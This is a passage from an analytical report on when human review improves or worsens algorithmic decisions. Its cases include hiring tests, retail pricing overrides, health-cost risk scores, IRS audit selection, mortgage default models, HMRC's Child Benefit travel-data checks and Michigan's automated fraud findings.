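Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the officials' errors to limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. An inspector may have dealt with a firm's accountant for years, but an official who visits a house for a census probably sees little that the form doesn't already record. The assessors' figures are estimates too, so even this benchmark is a proxy for market value. Property owners seem not to have objected to the algorithm, since among those who owed the same tax, it made no difference to them whether an algorithm or an official had set the amount.

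### Overruling a hiring test

Managers who hire staff often trust what they learn in an interview over a test score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. The companies rolled out the test location by location, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

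Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who often overruled the test with managers who rarely did, but they did not randomly assign which managers could overrule it. For each person a manager hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a higher rating who went unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible to get the manager's exception rate. For example, suppose a manager has three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones and hires one of each. The yellow recruit was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is one third.

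The average rate was 22%. Workers stayed 6% to 7% less time for each standard deviation by which their manager's rate was higher. This comparison could be misleading because the data don't include job offers. A manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one turns the job down appears to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues allowed for local unemployment and the mix of applicants. They also compared applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

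Job tenure is a proxy for the quality of a recruit. It matters to these companies because they pay for weeks of training and their typical worker leaves after 99 days. But a worker may also stay because nobody else will hire him, and a manager might reasonably hire a fast worker who is likely to leave early. To check whether managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers, Hoffman and colleagues used records of tasks completed per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the companies. Managers with exception rates one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of 8.4. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

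The managers were therefore probably not giving up long service to get much faster workers. But the test's colours did not predict speed either, since green, yellow and red workers completed similar numbers of tasks. A company that cared only about output per hour would have had little reason to stop its managers from making exceptions. Neither length of service nor output per hour measures accuracy or how a worker treats customers. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover that their judgement was poor.

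### Which overrides to allow

Overrides can do harm on average and still help in some cases. In a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts, a program identified products that stores should stop stocking, and the retailer's merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the program in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides lost money on established and declining products but made money on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the program has little sales history for a newer part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon be old enough to need it.

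Profit in this trial depended partly on the assumed cost of holding stock, because parts on a shelf tie up money. The company put this at 25% of a product's cost, and the conclusions were the same at 20% and 30%.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a company can identify bad overrides in advance. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, where a program sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can replace it with a deeper discount, and they did so for about 7% of prices. In two trials, Zalando blocked these changes for a randomly chosen part of its range without telling the managers.

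The first trial lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Overrides were ranked by how the company's forecast of the profit margin at the manager's price compared with its forecast at the program's price, and the trial included only those in the lower half. The second trial lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their forecast margins. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had proposed a change.

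| Effect of blocking overrides | First trial: lower-ranked overrides | Second trial: all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% figure is so large partly because these products earned little with the managers' discounts, and one half of them would have lost money on average. In the second trial, blocking overrides in the upper half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those in the lower half appeared to increase it, although that increase could be due to chance.

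Zalando's managers applied the same discount to a product in every country, while the program set a separate one for each. Other staff approved the changes in batches that could contain thousands of products, and checked only whether the overall level of discounts fitted each country's limits. Some overrides did help, and Huelden and colleagues think this may be because managers could exceed limits built into the program, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. The designers had added these limits to prevent drastic errors, but a manager who understood the product could sometimes see that a drastic change was right.

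A two-week profit figure may overstate the program's benefit. Managers sometimes discount clothes because the warehouse holds too many. Blocking the discount preserves the margin on each item sold but leaves more items to clear at the end of the season. Whether the program still shows a gain depends on how the profit figure accounts for unsold stock.

Zalando could rank its overrides because its forecasts covered both prices. A benefit office could not rank its officers' overrides this way if its program relied only on a missing flight.

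### When the score itself is wrong

In these trials the program worked as its designers intended. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault caused a program to miscalculate some risk scores for a time. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline use these scores, which range from 1 to 20, to help decide which reports to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

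The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that didn't match that information. This is evidence against strong automation bias in that office, but only for errors that conflict with what a worker can see, since she has no reason to question a wrong score that matches the file.

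The fault was an accident and did not select families at random, so those it affected may have differed from the others. The benchmark, a correctly calculated score, is also a proxy because it predicts recorded events, such as a child's later placement in foster care, which depend partly on the authorities' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that the workers resisted miscalculated scores, but not that their overrides made children safer.

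Managers may be able to encourage such resistance. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information-systems researcher, in which some loan officers were encouraged to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically. These officers made more accurate and fairer decisions. If the result holds elsewhere, the benefit of review depends on what managers ask of reviewers as well as what they allow. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the improvement would cover the cost of the officers' extra time, as it must for review to be worthwhile.

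### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

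The average depends heavily on whether the people or the AI system performed better alone. Combining the two improved on the people's results when the people were better, but made the system's results worse when the system was better. People who are worse at a task are presumably also worse at judging when to trust their own answer. The valuations in Dakar fit this pattern, as officials who had less information than the algorithm used made its results worse when they could influence them.

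Requiring people with AI to outperform both people alone and AI alone is a demanding standard, and not always the relevant one. An office whose officers would otherwise work unaided needs to know whether a program improves their decisions, and in the pooled experiments people with AI usually did better than people alone. An office that already has an accurate program and is deciding whether to pay for reviewers should use the stricter standard.

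The AI systems in these experiments are now outdated. If the pattern still holds, human changes worsen more decisions now that systems are better, at least where people have no information that the systems lack.

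## Statistical studies of systems in health care, tax, lending and social media

Institutions rarely let researchers randomly assign who may override a system already in use. More often, researchers obtain the scores such a system has given to real people and compare them with an outcome closer to the goal than the proxy is.

Suppose a system gives each person a score R, which predicts the proxy M. Researchers take people with the same score and check whether M has the same average in two groups, A and B:

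$$E[M \mid R, A] = E[M \mid R, B]$$

They then repeat the check with the goal G, or with the closest thing they can measure. If the groups match on M but differ on G, the system predicts the proxy equally well for both, and the problem is the choice of proxy. If the groups also differ on M, the prediction is inaccurate for at least one of them.

The measure closest to G is still a proxy, though a better one. Most of these studies also provide little evidence about the effects of removing human review, because the amount of review did not change during the periods they covered. Mortgage lending is the exception, because lenders examined borrowers less and less over the years studied.

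### Medical bills in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, many use a commercial algorithm to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the data behind the scores and the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results.

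The algorithm predicts the cost of a patient's care over the next year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

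The algorithm did not use race. To see how the difference arose, suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One lives near a clinic, can take time off work and trusts her doctor. The other has a long bus journey and an employer who docks her pay, so she keeps fewer appointments and sees fewer specialists, and her insurer pays less for her care that year. The algorithm learns from many such records that patients like her have low costs, predicts the same for her next year, and ranks her below the first patient.

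Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have helped, because Black patients' costs understated how ill they were.

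The team tested the choice of proxy directly by training three models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
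| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged the models by how much future spending they identified would choose the first model. The Society of Actuaries used cost to measure accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

A better-known figure from the same paper, a rise in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients whom the original algorithm had placed above that threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows how far the original ranking was from treating equally sick patients alike. Because the calculation uses how ill each patient turned out to be, a retrained model could not be expected to achieve the same increase.

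The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect proxy for the programme's goal of helping people, because the sickest patient may not be the one a nurse can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues assume, as the hospitals do, that patients with the greatest needs benefit most. A count of diagnoses also misses illness in people with the worst access to care, because they rarely see a doctor, so the measured gap is probably too small.

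Doctors had a chance to correct the ranking. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile and gave them information from the patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than randomly picked patients with the same scores would have had. Doctors may have chosen people who they thought would benefit or turn up, and administrative rules limited who could join. Still, there is little sign that the doctors' knowledge of their patients made up for the algorithm's choice of proxy.

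The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, by a total of 48,772. When the researchers and the company changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version, but the reduction came from a test on stored data and doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

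Later work has turned the finding into a routine question for developers, who can use *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on any quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-cost case to examine which risk factors a model should use. The choice matters because a variable such as distance from a clinic can improve a model's forecasts of bills but make it worse at finding illness.

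### Which tax errors to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, pays the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to working people on low and middle incomes. The credit is worth up to several thousand dollars a year, depending mainly on their earnings and the number of children living with them. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the work became possible after President Biden, on his first day in office, ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity.

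The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated the probability *b* that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhood. Let *B* be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, *Y* be 1 for an audited return, and *D* be the true difference in audit rates. One estimate, *D*<sub>p</sub>, weights each taxpayer by *b*. The other, *D*<sub>l</sub>, measures how steeply audits rise with *b*. In a large sample,

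$$D_p = D - \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B\mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)} \qquad D_l = D + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

If both covariances are positive, the first estimate is too low, the second is too high, and the true disparity lies between them. The team checked whether they were positive by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list race, and found that both were. The IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

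Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the EITC. A program selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns with no human examiner checking the selection. It targeted overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Suppose one claimant lists a nephew who lives elsewhere and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another, a self-employed builder, hides most of his income, receives $2,000 too much in credits, and avoids $15,000 in tax. A program that ranks people by overclaimed credits puts the first claimant above the builder, even though the builder owes $17,000 in total.

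A tax authority usually learns the correct tax only for the people it chooses to audit, so it is hard to tell what a different selection rule would have found. The IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to simulate other rules for choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%.

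| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

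The IRS could not use the two rules based on true amounts, because those amounts are known only after an audit. Comparing these rules with the others separates the effect of the target from the effect of poor prediction. Changing the target reverses the racial difference because overclaimed credits and hidden business income occur in different groups. Black claimants more often listed an ineligible child, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, but hidden income has no such limit.

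Prediction errors widened the gap. A perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in the actual audits. One possible reason is that the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, so a man who claims his own child may look ineligible. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at over four points.

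Overclaimed credits were a poor proxy if the IRS wanted to recover as much unpaid tax as possible. If it wanted to protect the credits from improper claims, the program pursued that goal directly, though with biased errors, and the goal itself is questionable. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress did not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits first.

Cost helps explain the choice. In 2014, the IRS conducted 94% of its EITC audits by post. It sends a letter asking for proof and generally disallows the claim if no reply arrives in time. About two-thirds of these audits took place before the refund went out, so a claimant who missed the letter or couldn't find the documents would usually lose the money. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the cheapest audits are those in which nobody replies, that silence does not prove ineligibility, and that non-response is more common among Black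 taxpayers. An office that counted every disallowed claim as a detected error would therefore overstate how well its program worked.

Examiners' time cost an average of $23.09 for an ordinary EITC audit and $369.70 for one with substantial business income. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* says an average EITC audit takes five hours. That would put an ordinary audit at under $5 an hour, so the two sources must be counting different work. Switching to total underreporting as the basis for choosing audits would raise the share that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%. The average audit would cost about $310 more, or roughly ten times as much. It would also find about $4,200 more if the IRS used predicted amounts, though the IRS might not collect all of that. With a fixed staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer people.

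The form of the prediction matters as well as its subject. A program can estimate either the probability that a tax return contains an error above some threshold or the size of the error. The first approach treats a $1,000 error and a $100,000 error alike if both exceed the threshold. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that replacing simple models with more flexible ones that estimate this probability moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Standard techniques for making algorithms fairer reduced some differences between income groups but greatly weakened performance. Changing what the model predicted worked better in the simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, reducing the share of audited claimants who were Black and finding more unpaid tax.

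### Clicks in place of what users want

A social media company can't ask users about every post, so it ranks posts by how likely users are to click, reply or share. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this proxy on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They registered their main comparisons in advance. For each participant, they collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest and the posts that a newest-first order would have shown, then asked the participant about both.

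The algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Participants said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but did not prefer the political posts it chose. An average satisfaction score would therefore have hidden the proxy's failure on politics.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to favour posts from their own side. What people say they want is also an imperfect measure, since someone may tell a researcher that she wants fewer arguments and still be glad to have read one. The newest-first order is also automatic, so the audit can't show what a human editor would add.

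### Default models after lenders stopped asking

American banks used to keep many of the mortgages they made, so they lost money when a borrower defaulted. With securitisation, a lender sells its loans and investors bear most of that risk. In the subprime market, which serves borrowers with weak credit records, lenders securitised about 30% of new loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what else a loan officer had learned, such as that the borrower was about to lose his job. A lender that expected to sell the loan had little reason to look for such information, as in Stein's model of soft information.

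Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, examined what this did to statistical models of default. In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants have identical credit scores and paperwork. Eighty are financially sound and each have a 5% chance of default, while the other 20 are in trouble and each have a 40% chance. A loan officer interviews them all and turns away 15 of the 20 in trouble. The lender makes 85 loans and expects six defaults, a rate of about 7%. A model that learns from these loans will predict about 7% for anyone with the same score. If the interviews stop, the lender makes all 100 loans and expects 12 defaults, but the model still predicts 7% because it learned from borrowers whom a loan officer had already screened.

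The first sign of such a change was in interest rates. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together accounted for about 3% of the variation in the rates that subprime borrowers paid. By 2006, they accounted for almost 50%. Rates also became more uniform among borrowers with the same credit score. This effect was strongest among borrowers with low scores, about whom a loan officer's enquiries would have revealed the most. Rajan and colleagues could not observe these enquiries, so they inferred their decline from the patterns in rates.

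They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans, and used it to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitisation increased. It was larger for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little proof of income and assets. One would expect this pattern if the model lacked soft information, because a loan officer has less left to discover about a borrower with full documents and an excellent score.

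Loans with little documentation also rose from about a quarter of the total to 45% in those years, but the model had separate coefficients for them, so the change in mix alone can't explain the errors. House prices are a more serious alternative explanation, but the model was already underpredicting defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues added the change in each state's house prices after the loan and kept refitting the model on recent data, about half of the error remained. They also fitted the model to part of the early period and tested it on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation. The average error was close to zero.

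This is the closest evidence in these studies that a proxy can decay as people stop checking the information it stands for. But screening declined because lenders' incentives changed, and no program replaced the loan officers in a controlled way. The data also cover the whole market rather than individual lenders, so other changes in the same years could explain some of the remaining error. The published version, by Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), places more emphasis on lenders' active response. As securitisation grew, lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported variables even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. This behaviour fits well with Goodhart's account of people adjusting to a measure.

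*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) compares borrowers at one moment instead of over several years. Lenders found it easier to sell low-documentation loans when the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Loans to borrowers just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than loans to those just below, although the higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. This suggests that lenders had examined the loans above 620 less carefully.

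Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute the cause. They argue that lenders had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb for when to look harder at an applicant, following guidance from the large mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If so, the jump in defaults would not show that securitisation made lenders careless. The dispute matters less for the value of human review, because on both accounts lenders looked harder at people below 620, and the borrowers who passed this closer inspection defaulted less than their scores would suggest.

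*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002), however, found that Freddie Mac's automated system predicted default more accurately than manual underwriters did and could approve more applicants, particularly from groups that lenders had underserved. The company had an interest in this result because the study relied on its system and data, but the randomised trial of car loans also favoured the program it tested.

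Refitting a model on recent loans can make its forecasts accurate again, but only after enough of those loans have defaulted. In the hypothetical example, the new forecast would be 12%, but the lender still could not tell the 20 troubled applicants from the other 80. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, four months after an index tied to the highest-rated subprime securities had begun to fall.

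## Before-and-after comparisons where review was cut

Institutions sometimes cut human review for reasons unrelated to research, such as a staff shortage, a new computer system or a pandemic. Auditors and journalists can then compare decisions made before and after the cut. These comparisons cover real cases, but other things usually change at the same time, and the institution that made the cut keeps most of the records.

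### Child Benefit and the payroll check

The hypothetical benefit office has a close counterpart in Britain. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK. After the first claim, a family may not hear from HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates without telling HMRC can collect the money for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find such people using flight records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

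The proxy for living abroad was an apparent absence of more than 12 weeks. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like one that was taken. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives the example of a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching also left out ferries and trains, and people from Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin seemed never to have returned. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the records alone could not establish where someone lived.

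HMRC began with a pilot in 2024, using a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked the payroll records that employers send to HMRC for signs that a claimant still had a job in the UK. This took some judgement, because those records also contain pensions, and a company director can stay on the payroll while living abroad. If the job looked genuine, HMRC left the payments alone. It immediately suspended payments to everyone else and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. Of the people whose payments it suspended, 61% were ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations.

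For the larger rollout in August 2025, HMRC planned to use staff with experience of investigating tax credits, but they were not available in time. It considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a workshop in May 2025, working-level staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The Treasury's written answer in UK Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025) gives a different reason for the change, which is that HMRC left out the check "in order to streamline the process". No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risk. A cross-government board approved the expansion based on the pilot, without knowing that HMRC was about to change the process.

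HMRC told the auditors that staff, not a program, made each decision to suspend payments. The rollout therefore kept people in the process but removed the information that had helped them recognise a wrong flag. The table uses the auditors' figures, which run to April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
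| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible people among those suspended | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

The pilot's check improved accuracy modestly. If everyone it cleared was eligible, it caught 527 of 1,938 wrong flags, or 27%, and raised precision from 54% to 61%. HMRC did not investigate the people the check cleared, so some of them may have been emigrants.

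Published counts of the families affected differ because some leave out the payroll cases. The National Audit Office's summary refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants who lost payments without warning, which fits the 8,829 in the table. Adding the 5,327 whom HMRC later cleared through payroll records gives 14,156.

### How much the missing check explains

The share of eligible people among those suspended rose from 39% to 59%, or 21 percentage points before rounding. If HMRC had run the later payroll check first, 5,327 people would have kept their payments. Of the remaining 18,467 people, 8,829 (48%) were eligible. On this estimate, the missing check accounts for about 12 of the 21 points.

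The missing check may account for less. HMRC reintroduced the check at the end of October in a simpler form that tended to favour the claimant, and it cleared 22% of matches, up from 13% in the pilot. If the stricter check had again cleared 13%, about 3,000 people would have avoided suspension and 54% of the rest would have been eligible. The missing check would then explain only about 6 of the 21 points. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because, as a minister conceded in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), HMRC could not fully separate people cleared by payroll records from people who sent in evidence.

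The auditors also report that confirmed ineligible cases fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Changes other than the missing check must explain this fall. The auditors divided by all matches, including those that payroll records cleared, so the result would be the same whether HMRC ran an identical check first or last.

The pilot checked travel data for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout went back five years. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had started. A family that had spent four months abroad in 2021 and lived in Leeds ever since could receive a letter. Some enquiries concerned children born after the absence.

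HMRC's explanation is that, after the complaints began, it let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. It did this to restore payments quickly. If some emigrants falsely said they lived in the UK, the 14,156 includes people who were not eligible, and the rollout was more accurate than it looks.

The full scheme may also have been less accurate than the pilot. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so it counted silence as ineligibility, much as the American tax authority did in its postal audits. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC would have recorded a resident who gave up on the longer form as correctly flagged. Even in the pilot, appeals later overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility,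 The Detail reports.

The result also depends on when cases are counted. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave Parliament monthly figures for the first rollout. Of the cases HMRC had closed by November, 8% were ineligible, but the share was 41% by February and 39% by July. Someone who saw only the November figures could have concluded that the scheme was wrong about nine people in ten. HMRC could clear many eligible people quickly from payroll records or by telephone, but it had to wait for deadlines to pass before ending anyone's payments.

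Northern Ireland received much of the early attention, and the travel data performed very badly there: 744 of the 826 people investigated (90%) were eligible. But those 826 people were a small part of the rollout, and excluding them lowers the overall share of eligible people by only about one percentage point.

The number of suspensions mattered more than the drop in accuracy. If the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot, its 23,794 suspensions would still have affected about 9,200 eligible people, compared with 1,411 in the pilot. The drop in accuracy added about 5,000 more. HMRC had judged the pilot a success, and it was by HMRC's own measure, even though nearly two in five of the people suspended in the pilot were entitled to the money.

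HMRC also expanded faster than complaints could reach it. It opened about 200 to 430 enquiries a week until mid-September, when it began to scale up. By mid-October, the growing number of calls had shown that something was wrong. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, and did not stop until the end of the month. Claimants had a month to reply to the letters, so much of the rollout was under way before the first large group reached its deadline.

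### Savings and losses

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. Both figures work out at roughly £6,300 per ineligible claim, so the shortfall comes from finding fewer ineligible claims, not smaller ones. HMRC originally planned to identify 20,475 ineligible claims in the year, which would have taken about 33,000 suspensions at the pilot's success rate and about 54,000 at the rollout's.

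Even the lower savings are large compared with the compensation HMRC paid for the errors. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63 each. Most of the other harm fell on claimants. HMRC backdated their payments, but they had gone without the money in the meantime and had to gather bank statements, travel tickets and letters from schools and doctors. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the auditors the average wait because it had designed its performance measures around fraud and error.

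HMRC had to handle more than 22,500 calls, and it has not yet revised its estimate of the scheme's running costs. Before the rollout, it expected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, when the usual minimum for such schemes is £3. Even a much lower return could therefore pass the Treasury's test, which does not depend on how many eligible families lose their payments for a month.

### The second rollout

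HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the beginning. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records and excluded claimants from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It also shortened the forms and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

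The most important change for eligible families is probably that HMRC now asks for evidence and gives people a month to reply before it suspends any payments. A wrongly flagged resident who replies therefore has to do some paperwork but loses no income. This protection doesn't depend on better data, and HMRC could have included it in the pilot. It helps less if the letter goes astray or the recipient can't respond in time.

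By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries concerned ineligible people, which Marks contrasts with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% is based on cases that include everyone whom payroll records cleared after suspension, and HMRC now removes such people before opening an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's figure is about 51%, so there is not yet evidence that the new process targets enquiries better than the old one would with a payroll check added. The comparison is preliminary because five-sixths of the new enquiries are still open and the first rollout's early figures were badly misleading.

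The payroll check also does not cover self-employed people or people living on benefits, who according to The Detail make up most of the cases. More experience with the check won't change that. The letter is still the main check for these people.

Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to look for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against investigating anyone whose time abroad came before the award. A longer period was one of the unplanned changes in the first rollout, so how useful the safeguards are will depend on whether HMRC tests them before it sends the letters.

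### Michigan's computer-made fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from some decisions when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system cost about $44 million. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, one purpose was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold. In tens of thousands of cases, the agency found fraud and imposed a penalty without any employee examining the file.

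The agency stopped this practice in August 2015 under pressure from the federal government, and has since left all fraud decisions to trained staff. It rechecked the earlier findings in stages, and its totals changed during the review.

| Type of decision | Stage of the review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | First review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
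| Computer, then staff | Part-way, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then staff | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The highest figure, 93%, is also the best known. Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings, or 93%. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* applied that rate to the state's unemployment fraud findings in general, although according to the article the agency had reviewed only some of the 53,633 cases. Several years later, Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* still gave 93% as the system's error rate.

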